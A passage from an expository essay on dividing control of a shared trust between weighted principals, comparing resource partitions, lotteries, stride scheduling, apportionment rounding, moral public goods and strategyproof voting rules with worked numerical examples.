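Ben: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

Ben can't lose by switching to the lottery, because he would get nothing without it. Ana takes on all the risk, because she was guaranteed 60% of the hunting and now has a 40% chance of getting none. She would object if her first acres mattered more to her than her last.

The odds also depend on whether the trustee starts with the lottery or lets Ana and Ben reach one by bargaining. Ben's land is worth nothing to him after a partition, so his bargaining position is weak. Suppose they agree to a lottery in which Ana wins with probability *p*. Her gain over the partition is *p* − 0.6 and his is 1 − *p*. Kaczmarek and colleagues settle trades by maximizing the product of the two gains, which is highest at *p* = 0.8. Ben would then have a 20% chance of a ban, half of what his weight gives him in a direct lottery.

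The result changes if Ben wants only a refuge, a part of the estate where nobody ever hunts. A partition gives him this with certainty and leaves Ana her 60%. Time-sharing never gives him a refuge, because Ana can open the whole estate to hunters during her years.

Domain division may suit a ban even better. Suppose 30% of what Ana cares about on the estate is hunting and 70% is farming, while Ben cares only about banning hunting. If he controls hunting and she controls farming, he scores 1 and she scores 0.7, so both do better than in the lottery. But the two areas have to be separate. If the farms fail because nobody may shoot the deer that eat the crops, Ana's control of farming is worth much less.

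Average welfare is different because it is a property of the whole population. Suppose that Ana now cares about total welfare and Ben about average welfare, and that they have 100 plots of land. Each plot can support ten people with a welfare of 2 or one person with a welfare of 10. Ana would always choose the ten people and Ben the one. After a 60/40 partition, 600 people have a welfare of 2 and 40 people have a welfare of 10, so the total is 1,600 and the average is 2.5. The total is 60% of the way from Ben's plan (1,000) to Ana's (2,000), but the average is only 6% of the way from Ana's plan (2) to Ben's (10), because her people outnumber his.

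Time-sharing has the same problem if Ben averages over everyone who ever lives. If he instead averages within each period and then across periods, his periods count in full and he gets 0.4. He would also get 0.4 from a partition if each plot always held the same number of people, since the average would then be a simple sum over plots. So an aim that concerns the whole world can sometimes be divided.

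### Preferences about other people's shares

Ben's ban is an external preference because it concerns what happens on Ana's land. Domain division is meant to give each principal a protected area, but external preferences can undermine that protection, as the economist Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). Sen starts from the idea that society should leave some choices to the individual alone, such as the colour of their own walls or whether to sleep on their back or their belly, even if most of their neighbours disapprove.

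Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) retells Amartya Sen's best-known example. Lewd and Prude have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
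| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |

Suppose Prude and Lewd each have the right to decide for themselves whether to read the book. Because of Prude's right, "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads", and because of Lewd's, "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads". But both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the rankings form a circle in which every outcome ranks below another. If both use their rights, Lewd reads the book, although both would have been happier if Prude had read it.

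Prude and Lewd could sign a contract requiring Prude to read the book and Lewd not to. Someone would have to enforce it, since Prude would still rather throw the book away.

A lottery for control avoids the circle by removing the separate rights. If Lewd wins, Prude reads the book, and if Prude wins, nobody does. With equal chances, Prude prefers the lottery to both of them using their rights, which gives him his worst outcome. Lewd prefers it too if he rates reading the book himself as less than halfway from his worst outcome to his best. But the lottery gives Lewd a 50% chance of power over what Prude reads, which the rights were supposed to prevent.

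The other way out is to exclude such preferences. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* describes restrictions on people's preferences as a standard escape from Sen's paradox. It seems reasonable to ignore the neighbours' preferences about wall colours, but this exclusion is much harder to defend for moral theories. If Ben opposes hunting for the animals' sake, the animals on Ana's land matter to him as much as those on his own, so a trustee who disregards them discards most of Ben's view.

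### Goods that everyone values a little

People can also share external preferences. Many, for example, want extreme poverty to end, whoever pays for it. In *Moral public goods*, Christiano (2020) describes a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble cares enough about the peasants to want all the nobles to give, but not enough to give alone. He calls redistribution in this situation a *moral public good*. As with a public park, each person benefits from everyone's contributions, but here the benefit is that the world contains something they think is good.

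A plain split underfunds goods that every party values. Suppose ten principals with equal weights share $1 million. Each gets one point for every $1,000 spent on its own project, none for money spent on the others' projects, and 0.2 points for every $1,000 that anyone spends on poverty relief. A principal who moves $1,000 from its own project to poverty relief loses a net 0.8 points, so nobody does it.

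| Arrangement | Spent on poverty relief | Points for each principal |
|---|---|---|
| Partition, no agreement | $0 | 100 |
| Lottery for control | $0 | 100 expected |
| Everyone pools their money | $1,000,000 | 200 |
| Nine pool, one doesn't | $900,000 | 180 for the nine, 280 for the other |

Pooling doubles everyone's points, but each principal would do even better by staying out while the others pay. The lottery doesn't help, because the winner spends the whole million on its own project.

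With these linear values, a principal gains from full pooling only if the shared good's value to it, as a fraction of its own project's value, exceeds its weight. For Ana, that fraction must be above 0.6, and the health-education programme qualifies at 0.7. With ten equal principals, the fraction only needs to be above 0.1. Dividing control among more people therefore makes agreement more valuable, but it also gives each person less reason to contribute alone.

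The same problem can arise between countries. Christiano supposes that people in rich countries care equally about themselves, their country and the world. He suggests that if their governments acted separately, each might send 10% of its redistribution abroad, though everyone would prefer a joint commitment to send 50%. Commenters on his post doubted that this explains much about charity. They argued that people who really wanted to end poverty would have tried harder to coordinate foreign aid, though one commenter later admitted to having forgotten the World Bank.

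Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses a larger model to ask who would fund such goods in the long-term future. It divides $100 trillion equally among 10 billion people, so each has $10,000. They can buy basic goods, a personal project that nobody else values, or a good that everyone values very slightly. If *x*, *y* and *g* are the dollars spent on each, a person's utility is

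√*x* + 0.025*y* + 0.000000000005*g*.

A person acting alone spends $400 on basics, the point where another dollar on them is worth only 0.025 to her. She puts the other $9,600 into her personal project and nothing into the shared good. If everyone agrees to give together, each dollar she gives comes with a dollar from every other person. The shared good then gets $10 billion, which is worth 0.05 to her, twice as much as a dollar for her own project. Each person therefore spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on the shared good. This gives the shared good $99 trillion in total, whereas a single owner of all $100 trillion would give it nothing.

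The result depends on how people decide how much to give. Forethought notes that many people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes however much good each dollar does, and agreements to match one another's gifts wouldn't change what such people spend. A single owner can also give more than many owners with the same total wealth. If everyone keeps $1 for personal use and spends the rest on the shared good, one owner of $1,000 gives $999, while a hundred owners with $10 each give $900 in total. In that case, a lottery for control of the money funds the shared good better than a partition does.

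Voluntary agreements are hard to arrange in large groups. An *assurance contract* commits people to pay only if enough others sign. In one of Forethought's calculations, 1,000 people each value a dollar of shared spending at 1% of a dollar for themselves, and the contract takes effect if 90% sign. If it succeeds, signers pay $1 and get $9 of value. In the equilibrium where everyone is equally likely to sign, it succeeds about a third of the time, because each person hopes enough others will sign without them. Both Christiano and Forethought therefore see a role for taxation. Ana and Ben's trustee is in a similar position to a government, because the trustee already holds the money and can fund the shared good without collecting signatures. But the trustee would have to find out who values the good, and principals might have reason to lie.

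### Turning a budget into a lottery

Even when everyone's values add up, the trustee can't always convert a budget into a lottery with the same shares. Participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which public projects their city should fund, is an example. A city might want to fund 62.5% of the cost of each of two projects, but have to build each one completely or not at all. A lottery that gives each project a 62.5% chance may not be an exact substitute, even though the percentages match.

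*Fair Lotteries for Participatory Budgeting* (Aziz, Lu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the difficulty is the total cost. Suppose the budget is $100,000 and two projects cost $80,000 each. Funding 62.5% of each would use the whole budget. But a lottery funds each project fully or not at all, so it spends $0, $80,000 or $160,000. To spend $100,000 on average, it must sometimes fund both projects and overspend by $60,000. In general, if the average cost equals the budget and some results cost less, others must cost more.

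Their repair limits the gap to one project. If a result is over budget, removing some project brings it back within the limit, and if it is under budget, adding some project uses up the rest. Aziz and colleagues call this "budget balanced up to one project" and prove that a lottery with this property exists for every fractional budget. The trustee can run it as follows:

- Pick two projects that have only part of their funding.
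- Move money at random from one to the other until one of them has all its funding or none. Set the odds so that each project's expected funding stays the same.
- Repeat until at most one project has partial funding.
- Fund that last project with a probability equal to the fraction it has.

Only the last step changes the total cost. In the example, the first move gives one project its full $80,000 and leaves the other with $20,000, a quarter of its cost. The second project then has a 25% chance of going ahead. Overall, the city has a 25% chance of building both projects and a 75% chance of building exactly one, so each project has the intended 62.5% chance.

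A stricter repair would require an overspent result to come back within budget whichever project the city removed. Aziz and colleagues show that this is sometimes impossible. In a version of their example, the budget is $100,000, a small project costs $1,000 and two large ones cost $51,000 each. The small one has full funding, so the city always builds it, and the large ones have about 97% each. Unless the city sometimes builds all three, no result costs more than $52,000, so the average can't reach $100,000. But all three together cost $103,000, and removing the small one still leaves the city $2,000 over budget.

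If the city can't overspend at all, it can run the same procedure with a target equal to the budget minus the cost of the most expensive project. That works well when every project is small, but with the two $80,000 projects, the target falls to $20,000 and each project's chance drops from 62.5% to 12.5%.

The same paper distinguishes a proportional chance of choosing the whole outcome from control of a proportional share of the budget. Suppose 40 of 100 voters all want the same two projects, costing $40,000 and $60,000, and value them equally. A 40% chance of controlling the whole $100,000 is worth 0.8 projects to them, while controlling 40% of the budget is worth one project, because $40,000 buys the cheaper one. Aziz and colleagues' stronger standard guarantees such a group at least what its share of the budget would buy. They give an algorithm that meets this standard in expectation when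 voters either approve or disapprove of each project. Every result it can produce is within one project of the budget and satisfies full justified representation, which protects groups whose members only partly agree. Its running time can grow exponentially, but a faster version guarantees the slightly weaker extended justified representation.

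## How far can the result stray from the weights?

Ana's expected share of the trust is 60% under every method. A resource partition gives her exactly that share, but a lottery for control gives her either everything or nothing.

*Variance* measures this spread. It is the average squared distance between the share she gets and the share she expects. In a single draw, she has a 60% chance of ending up 0.4 above her expected share and a 40% chance of ending up 0.6 below it, so the variance is

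0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

For a principal with weight *p*, the variance of one draw is *p*(1 − *p*). Its square root, the *standard deviation*, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the share. Here it is 0.49.

If the trustee makes a separate draw each year, good and bad luck partly cancel out. After *n* independent draws, the variance of the share of draws a party wins is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which is 0.024 for Ana after ten draws.

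| Method | Standard deviation of Ana's share | Chance that Ana gets less than half | Chance that Ben gets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource partition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten scheduled turns | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten independent draws | 0.15 | 17% | 0.6% |
| One draw | 0.49 | 40% | 60% |

The schedule always gives Ana six turns and Ben four, and neither is ever more than 0.4 of a turn away from their proportional share at any point. Ten random draws give that split only a quarter of the time.

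When lots are drawn, a principal's share varies more relative to its weight if that weight is small. Keeping the standard deviation of the share to at most a tenth of the weight takes 67 draws for Ana and 150 for Ben, but 9,900 for a principal with a weight of 0.01.

### Lotteries and schedules in computers

Computer scientists have compared draws with schedules over very long runs. A simple processor runs one program at a time, so the operating system gives programs short turns, called time slices, and decides which program goes next. In *Lottery Scheduling*, Waldspurger and Weihl (1994) proposed giving each program a number of tickets and drawing a winning ticket for every slice.

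Waldspurger and Weihl (1995), in *Stride Scheduling*, replaced the draw with a fixed rule. Each program has a *stride*, which is inversely proportional to its number of tickets, and a running total called its *pass*, which starts at one stride. The program with the lowest pass runs next, and its pass then goes up by its stride. If Ana has three tickets and Ben has two, their strides can be 2 and 3:

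| Turn | Ana's pass | Ben's pass | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Ana |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | Ben |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | Ana |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | Ben, if he wins ties |
| 5 | 6 | 9 | Ana |

This order matches the earlier five-turn schedule. The passes are now 8 and 9, each six higher than at the start, so the pattern repeats.

Under the lottery, the number of turns Ana gets in *n* draws has a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is her 60% share. That is 1.5 turns after ten draws, 4.9 after a hundred and 15.5 after a thousand. The share she receives gets closer to 60% over time, but the typical gap between her turns and her entitlement keeps growing. Under stride scheduling, two competing programs are never more than one turn away from their entitlements, however long they run. In *Lottery and Stride Scheduling*, Waldspurger (1995) derives this limit from the longest run of turns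 that the larger program can take. Ana can take at most two in a row, and Ben's entitlement grows by only 0.8 of a turn in that time.

Waldspurger and Weihl simulated both methods with tickets in a ratio of 7 to 3, which is close to Ana and Ben's 6 to 4. The error under stride scheduling stayed within one slice and returned to zero every ten slices, while the average error under the lottery kept rising. Over a million slices, the program with fewer tickets never waited more than 4 slices for its next turn under stride scheduling, but it waited as long as 39 under the lottery. At 19 to 1, its wait was almost always exactly 20 slices under stride scheduling and ranged from 1 to 194 under the lottery.

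Long waits matter more when a turn lasts a year instead of a tenth of a second. With an annual draw, Ben has about an 8% chance of getting none of the first five years. In *Charge-Based Proportional Scheduling*, Maheshwari (1995) similarly argues that lottery scheduling would fail to give programs their intended rates if they run for fewer than ten slices. Ana and Ben have only ten turns in total.

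Tests on real machines show the same difference. Waldspurger ran pairs of programs under the lottery for a minute, with ticket ratios from 1:1 to 10:1. Most of the measured ratios were close to the intended ones, but one run at 10:1 came out at 13.42:1, which he notes is within the range expected from chance. A 20:1 allocation came out at 19.08:1 over three minutes. Under stride scheduling, every measured ratio from 1:1 to 10:1 was within 1% of its target after only 30 seconds. The two tests used different computers and benchmark programs, but the gap in accuracy matches the mathematical prediction.

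Stride scheduling is less accurate when there are many programs of very different sizes. Waldspurger and Weihl describe one program with 100 tickets and a hundred others with one ticket each. The large program takes the first 100 slices in a row, when it should have had only 50. A hierarchical version, which first chooses between groups of programs and then within the winning group, reduced the largest error to 4.5 slices. The chairman algorithm would keep every error below one slice.

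The lottery has the advantage of needing no records. If a program joins, leaves or receives more tickets, the next draw uses the new numbers and nobody has to update anything else. The drawback for Ben is that he is no more likely to win after five losing years than after one, because the lottery keeps no record of his losses.

### Drawing lots only for what won't divide

The trustee can't always find a schedule that matches the weights exactly. With seven ministries, Ana is entitled to 4.2 and Ben to 2.8. But the trustee can give Ana four and Ben two, then draw lots for the seventh with a 20% chance for Ana and an 80% chance for Ben. Their expected totals then match their entitlements exactly. The standard deviation of each total is 0.4 of a ministry, compared with 1.3 if the trustee drew lots for all seven.

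The mathematician Geoffrey Grimmett proposed this kind of lottery for *apportionment*, the problem of dividing a legislature's seats among states or parties in proportion to their numbers. The method in his *Stochastic apportionment* (2002) randomly rounds every state's entitlement down or up to a neighbouring whole number. *In This Apportionment Lottery, the House Always Wins* (Gölz, Peters and Procaccia, 2022) explains how it would work in the US House of Representatives. After the 2020 census, New York's population entitled it to 26.56 of the 435 seats. It received 26, but would have kept its 27th seat if the census had counted 89 more residents. Under Grimmett's method, it would have had 26 seats for certain and a 56% chance of another. The 89 residents would have changed its expected number of seats by only about 0.0001.

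Under the rounding lottery, the standard deviation of a state's seat count is at most half a seat, however many seats the state has. If the House instead drew lots for all 435 seats independently, New York's standard deviation would be about five seats.

When several seats are left over, the lottery must not give a state more than one of them. Grimmett's method prevents this as follows:

- Put the states in random order along a line, with each state's section as long as its entitlement in seats.
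- Place a marker at a random point within the first unit of the line, then put further markers exactly one unit apart.
- Give each state one seat for every marker in its section.

A section 26.56 units long always contains either 26 or 27 markers, with a 56% probability of 27. Waldspurger's "multi-winner lottery" does much the same with tickets, drawing one winner at random and choosing the others at equal distances from it. With four winners per round and tickets in a ratio of 7 to 3, the method roughly halved the lottery's average error. In a longer simulation, the smaller program's longest wait fell from 49 slices to 7. But at 13 to 1, four winners weren't enough to guarantee the smaller program a slice in every round, and it could still go long periods without one.

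*The Census and the Second Law* (2017) objects that apportionment should find the best division for the populations a country actually has, rather than one that would be right on average over imagined repetitions. It also points out that a small state could end up with more seats than a larger one, though the rounding lottery limits how far this can go. A state entitled to 1.2 seats might get two while a state entitled to 1.4 gets one, but it could never get more seats than a state entitled to three. If a larger party always had to do at least as well as a smaller one, a single seat would always go to the largest party, so Ben would never have a chance. The objection to imagined repetitions applies much more strongly to a single draw for the whole trust, where the loser gets nothing.

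A fixed rounding rule can also be unfair in the long run. Gölz and colleagues note that a state entitled to 1.5 seats might get one at every apportionment, two thirds of its entitlement. A new rounding lottery each time would give each state the right number of seats on average, but a state could still lose many times in a row. Their technique, *cumulative rounding*, avoids this by linking the draws so that each state's running total always stays within one seat of its total entitlement. They suggest using it in Buchstein and Hein's proposed weighted lottery for choosing which EU countries nominate members of the European Commission. Linked draws would prevent the long periods without a commissioner that some countries could face in simulations of the original proposal.

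For two principals, the trustee can link the draws with a single random number. Let *U* be a random number between 0 and 1. After *t* turns, Ana should have had

*U* + 0.6*t*, rounded down,

and Ben should have had the rest. If *U* is 0.5, the order is Ana, Ben, Ana, Ben, Ana. If *U* is 0.1, it is Ben, Ana, Ben, Ana, Ana. Ana has a 60% chance of getting any particular turn, including the first, but she always gets exactly three out of five. Neither she nor Ben is ever a full turn ahead or behind.

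Gölz and colleagues developed cumulative rounding mainly for legislatures that add seats. Suppose four parties have weights of 1/6, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, and there are two seats. Grimmett's method can give one to each small party. If the legislature then adds a third seat, each large party is entitled to exactly one, so one of the small parties has to give up its seat. Cumulative rounding avoids this by treating each added seat as another round. Parties keep the seats they have, stay within one seat of their entitlements and receive those entitlements on average.

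*Monotone Randomized Apportionment* (2024) starts from the observation that correlation between parties' results can cause problems even when each party's expected seat total is correct. Suppose four parties are each entitled to half a seat and two of them are allies. If the allies always win or lose together, their alliance gets two seats or none. If exactly one ally wins each time, the alliance gets one seat. Each party has a 50% chance of a seat in both cases, but only the first arrangement could change which side has a majority.

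### Equal shares can have unequal value

A schedule can give each party exactly the right number of turns but the wrong share of the total value. Suppose nine of the trust's ten years are equally important, and an epidemic in the other year makes control worth five times as much. The ten years are then worth 14 ordinary years. If Ana is in charge during the epidemic, her six turns are worth 10 of the 14, or 71%. If Ben is in charge then, her six turns are worth only 43%.

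Suppose the epidemic is equally likely to come in any year. Ana's expected share of the value is still 60%, but its standard deviation is 0.14, almost as large as it would be with ten independent draws over equally important years. If the trustee draws lots every year, the standard deviation rises to 0.20. It would be zero if the two parties split the money 60/40 every year and each dollar in the epidemic year was worth five times as much to both.

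Land raises the same problem. If an estate has ten plots of equal size and only one has a well, six plots may be worth much more or much less than 60% of the estate.

If everyone can predict the important year and agrees on how much it matters, the trustee can count it as five turns. Ana could then control eight ordinary years while Ben controlled the epidemic year and one ordinary year. She would have 80% of the years but 57% of the value.

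Schedulers have a simpler version of the problem because programs don't always use their whole turn. In Waldspurger's example, two programs have 400 tickets each, but one uses only a fifth of each slice. The lottery scheduler raises that program to 2,000 tickets until its next win, so on average it wins five times as often and gets the same total time as the other. Stride scheduling instead raises the program's pass by only a fifth of its stride. The trustee could similarly count Ben's year as half a turn if a strike closed the trust for half of it.

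Both corrections measure time rather than value. Stride scheduling implicitly assumes, as Waldspurger acknowledges, that part of a turn now is worth the same as an equal part later. This is usually reasonable for a processor, but half a year during an epidemic may be worth far more to Ben than half a year after it.

### Who should want a gamble?

Whether a wide spread is bad for Ana and Ben depends on how much each additional part of the trust is worth to them. In the table below, a principal's utility is the square root of its share, the share itself or the share squared. The columns for ten draws assume that only the total over the decade matters.

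| Utility | Ana: split | Ana: ten draws | Ana: one draw | Ben: split | Ben: ten draws | Ben: one draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of share | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Share | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Square of share | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

The column for one draw never changes, because all three utilities are 0 for nothing and 1 for everything.

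If utility is the square root of the resources received, returns diminish and both principals prefer a split to drawing lots. Economists call this *risk aversion*. Ten draws are nearly as good as a split for both because very uneven totals are unlikely. A risk-averse principal who can't have a split should therefore push for many small draws instead of one large one.

With a square, each additional dollar is worth more than the last, and both do better with a single draw. Ben would turn down a guaranteed 60% of the trust for a 40% chance of everything, because 0.6² is only 0.36. Here the variance is a direct gain. The expected square of a share equals the square of the expected share plus the variance, so Ana gets

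0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60

from one draw and 0.36 + 0.024 = 0.384 from ten. The expensive bridge is a more extreme case, since anything less than its full cost is worth nothing.

Ana and Ben may also have different attitudes to risk. If her utility is the square root of her share and his is the square of his share, she prefers the split to the 60/40 draw (an expected utility of 0.77 against 0.60), while he prefers the draw (0.40 against 0.16). But both would prefer an 80/20 draw to the split, since it gives her an expected utility of 0.80 and him 0.20. Ben accepts a smaller chance than his 40% weight because 40% of the money is worth so little to him.

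## Which methods reward misrepresentation?

The 80/20 draw that suits both Ana and Ben depends on what Ben tells the trustee about his attitude to risk. Ana would accept any chance above about 77.5%, so Ben might do slightly better by claiming that he would refuse anything below 22%. A rule is *strategyproof* if no participant can gain by misreporting its preferences. Under such a rule, participants don't have to guess what the others will report, and the trustee can trust every report.

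### Why drawing a ballot keeps voters honest

Voting rules that don't use chance are rarely strategyproof. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that a strategyproof rule of this kind must either make one voter a dictator or limit the result to two options. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, then studied rules that do use chance. In his model, each voter ranks the options without ties, and the rule turns the rankings into a probability for each option. The rule is not strategyproof if a false ranking could ever raise some voter's expected utility.

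He gives three examples that pass:

- Put all the ballots in a hat, draw one and choose its top option.
- Draw two options from a hat and hold a majority vote between them.
- Flip a coin to decide which of these two procedures to use.

Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule is a lottery, with fixed odds, over simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one voter's ballot or can choose only between two fixed options.

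The second procedure is flawed because it can pick an option that everyone ranks below another. Suppose everyone ranks a hospital above a garden and a garden above a statue. If the trustee draws the garden and the statue, the garden wins, though everyone would have preferred the hospital. Gibbard shows that if there are at least three options and the rule must never make such a choice, only random dictatorship remains. He credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein.

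Random dictatorship is strategyproof because Ana's ballot can't change her chance of being drawn and matters only if the trustee draws it. She then gets whatever she put first, so she should put her real favourite there. This holds whether the odds are 60/40, 90/10 or even 100/0, as long as they don't depend on the ballots. The theorem therefore supports a lottery for control but gives no reason to match its odds to the aunt's weights.

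Gibbard called the strategyproof rules "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions", and another of his corollaries shows why. A strategyproof rule that never produces a lottery when some other lottery would be better for everyone must let the same person decide every time. The proof uses a compromise like the health-education programme, which Ana and Ben both prefer to the draw but neither ranks first.

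### Reporting how much you care

Gibbard's voters only rank the options, so the trustee can't tell whether Ana rates the programme at 0.7 or 0.1. Letting voters report exact utilities still doesn't allow a strategyproof rule to find good compromises. Aanund Hylland proved in an unpublished paper that, with at least three options, a strategyproof rule must be a random dictatorship if it picks an option that everyone likes best whenever one exists. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof.

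A random dictatorship can pass over a much better compromise. Dutta and colleagues describe 1,000 voters and 1,001 options, where every voter has a different favourite but all have the same second choice. A random dictatorship never picks that second choice, even if every voter likes it almost as much as their favourite.

Hylland's result depends on voters being able to have very slight preferences. Dutta and colleagues show that other strategyproof rules exist if a voter who prefers one option to another must do so by at least some fixed amount. But as that amount shrinks towards zero, any convergent sequence of these rules approaches a random dictatorship. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) extends Gibbard's conclusion to rules that assign probabilities to sets of options. The rules that meet the paper's conditions are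 also random dictatorships over single options.

A trustee could instead accept that some voters will have a reason to lie. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) studies rules that are strategyproof only for voters with certain preferences. One picks an option for certain if all but *k* voters rank it first, and otherwise draws a ballot. With *k* = 1, this prevents a single holdout among Kira's 100 delegates from forcing a 1% chance of pork pie on the other 99.

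Suppose 98 delegates favour the curry, one favours the pie and one favours the linguine. The linguine supporter rates linguine at 1, curry at 0.9 and pie at 0. If she votes honestly, the trustee draws a ballot and she expects

0.98 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.892.

If she votes for the curry, it wins outright and she gets 0.9, so she lies. She would have no reason to lie if she rated the curry at 0.5 or less. Lederer proves that this version of the rule is strategyproof for everyone whose favourite beats their second choice by at least as much as the second choice beats the worst option. He also proves that if voters may be almost indifferent between their top two options, no strategyproof rule that avoids any option everyone ranks below the same alternative can guarantee an option much more than its share of first-place votes.

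### Shares of a budget or of time

Gibbard's theorem doesn't cover voters who are indifferent between options. Voters are often indifferent in the model from *Fair mixing*, because each person either likes or dislikes each outcome. Other strategyproof rules are therefore possible, such as approval voting, which gives everything to the outcome that the most people like. But approval voting may give nothing to a camp with 40% of the voters.

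Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2005), in *Collective choice under dichotomous preferences*, proved that no rule can treat all voters alike and all outcomes alike while also being strategyproof, being efficient (no other mixture would help someone without hurting anyone) and giving each of *n* voters a utility of at least 1/*n*.

Aziz and colleagues compare three rules that guarantee everyone this minimum, so each has to sacrifice efficiency or strategyproofness.

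| Rule | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional Utilitarian | Each voter's 1/*n* goes to whichever outcome she likes has the most supporters | Efficiency |
| Egalitarian | Makes the lowest utility as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on | Strategyproofness, and any extra influence for larger groups |
| Nash product | Maximises the product of everyone's utilities | Strategyproofness |

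Their three-agent example shows how an agent can gain by lying under the Egalitarian rule. A club is choosing days for its meetings. Mia can come on Monday or Tuesday, Noor only on Tuesday and Omar only on Wednesday. If all three are honest, the rule puts half the meetings on Tuesday and half on Wednesday, so each of them can attend half. If Mia instead claims that she can come only on Monday, no two members appear to share a day, so each day gets a third of the meetings. Mia can then attend on both Monday and Tuesday, which gives her two thirds of the meetings, while Noor and Omar drop to one third each.

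The lie wouldn't help Mia under the other two rules. If everyone is honest, both put two thirds of the meetings on Tuesday and one third on Wednesday, so she can already attend two thirds.

The club could also make lying leave Mia worse off by barring her from the Tuesday meetings she said she couldn't attend. She would then get only one third. Aziz and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by lying under the Egalitarian rule if the organisers can exclude people from outcomes they claim to dislike. Organisers can exclude people from club meetings and cable television, but not from programmes broadcast over the air. Exclusion is also impossible for most moral aims, since a principal who wants less poverty in the world benefits when poverty falls, even if it hides that preference.

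Exclusion doesn't always prevent misrepresentation under the Nash product rule, because a voter can sometimes gain by claiming to like an outcome she dislikes. The known examples are large, however. Aziz and colleagues constructed one with 860 voters and found another with 36 by computer, and they leave open how small an example can be. A voter would need to know a lot about the other ballots to exploit this.

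The Conditional Utilitarian rule avoids these problems but can be inefficient. In one example with five voters, it gives four of the outcomes 20%, 10%, 10% and 60%. Splitting 30/70 between the first and the last would raise one voter's utility from 60% to 70% and leave everyone else's unchanged. The rule is always efficient with up to four voters. With eight, Aziz and colleagues' formula implies that no other mixture could raise everyone's utility by more than about 14%. With a thousand, the formula does not rule out a mixture that makes everyone more than three times as well off.

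The model also makes compromise easier than it is for Ana and Ben. If both approve of the health-education programme, the Conditional Utilitarian rule spends everything on it. Ana has no reason to hide her approval because the model treats the programme as equal in value to clinics for her. At her real value of 0.7, she might prefer to approve only clinics and let Ben's money pay for the programme.

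### Letting others pay

A plain resource partition requires no reports, since each principal spends its own share. But a principal can still gain by hiding its preferences from the others. Suppose a vaccination campaign costs $30,000 a year and has no use for more. Ana and Ben each get 1.5 points for every $1,000 the campaign receives and 1 point for every $1,000 that goes to their own project.

| Who pays for the campaign | Ana's points | Ben's points |
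|---|---|---|
| Both, in proportion to their weights | 87 | 73 |
| Ben alone | 105 | 55 |
| Ana alone | 75 | 85 |

Even by Ben's values alone, the campaign is a better use of money than schools, so he'll pay for all of it if he expects nothing from Ana. She can gain 18 points by persuading him that she doesn't care about vaccination. He could try the same thing, and if both hold out, the campaign may start late or not at all. In the poverty relief example, no principal wanted to pay alone, so there was nothing to exploit without an agreement.

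Formal rules can reduce this problem, but simple ones don't always remove it. In 2024, Aziz and colleagues proposed the *maximum payment rule* for dividing a budget. Each voter starts with an equal share of the budget. The project approved by the most voters who still have money receives everything those voters have left, and this step repeats until nobody has any money.

The maximum payment rule isn't efficient, but its results are easier to check than those of the Nash product rule, which can require shares that are irrational numbers. An extra vote for a project also never reduces its funding, though it can under the Nash product rule. If 40% of voters all approve the same project, the maximum payment rule ensures that, averaged over those voters, at least 20% of the budget goes to projects each one approves.

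It isn't strategyproof either. Suppose Pia approves a library and a swimming pool, two of her neighbours approve only the library, and a fourth resident approves the pool and a theatre. If everyone is honest, Pia and her neighbours pay for the library. Only the fourth resident then has money left, so the pool and the theatre tie. If the trustee breaks the tie in favour of the theatre, 75% of the budget goes to projects Pia likes. If she instead approves only the pool, her neighbours still fund the library, she and the fourth resident fund the pool, and the whole budget goes to projects she likes.

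Under the Conditional Utilitarian rule, Pia gets the same result by voting honestly. The fourth resident's money already goes to the pool because Pia's approval makes it more popular than the theatre, even though Pia's own money goes to the library. The maximum payment rule counts only approvals from voters with money left, so Pia has a reason to save her money. According to Aziz and colleagues, Brandl and others proved in 2021 that no strategyproof and efficient rule can meet even a minimal standard of fairness.

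### Misleading the trustee about turns and areas

A fixed schedule of turns also needs no reports. The trustee needs reports only to improve on the schedule, for example by counting an epidemic year as five ordinary turns. If the trustee asks Ana and Ben how much each year matters, each has reason to play down the years they expect to control and exaggerate the importance of the other's years. Ben could also pretend to be more patient than he is, so that Ana has to offer him more of the later turns in return for an early one.

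Domain division depends more on reports because it works best when each principal controls what it cares about most. A principal can exploit this by overstating its interest in an area its rival wants, then asking for compensation for giving it up. Under the points method with weights of 60 and 40, Ana's honest points were 60 for buildings, 30 for hiring and 10 for publicity, while Ben's were 30, 20 and 50. Ana ended up with 82.5 points and Ben with 55.

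Suppose Ana finds out how Ben will distribute his points and reports 31, 21 and 48 instead. She still outbids him on buildings and hiring, and he narrowly outbids her on publicity. But the trustee now thinks losing publicity is a large sacrifice for her, so she keeps all of buildings and hiring and gets about 19% of publicity. By her real values, she has 91.9 points, while Ben has only 40.7.

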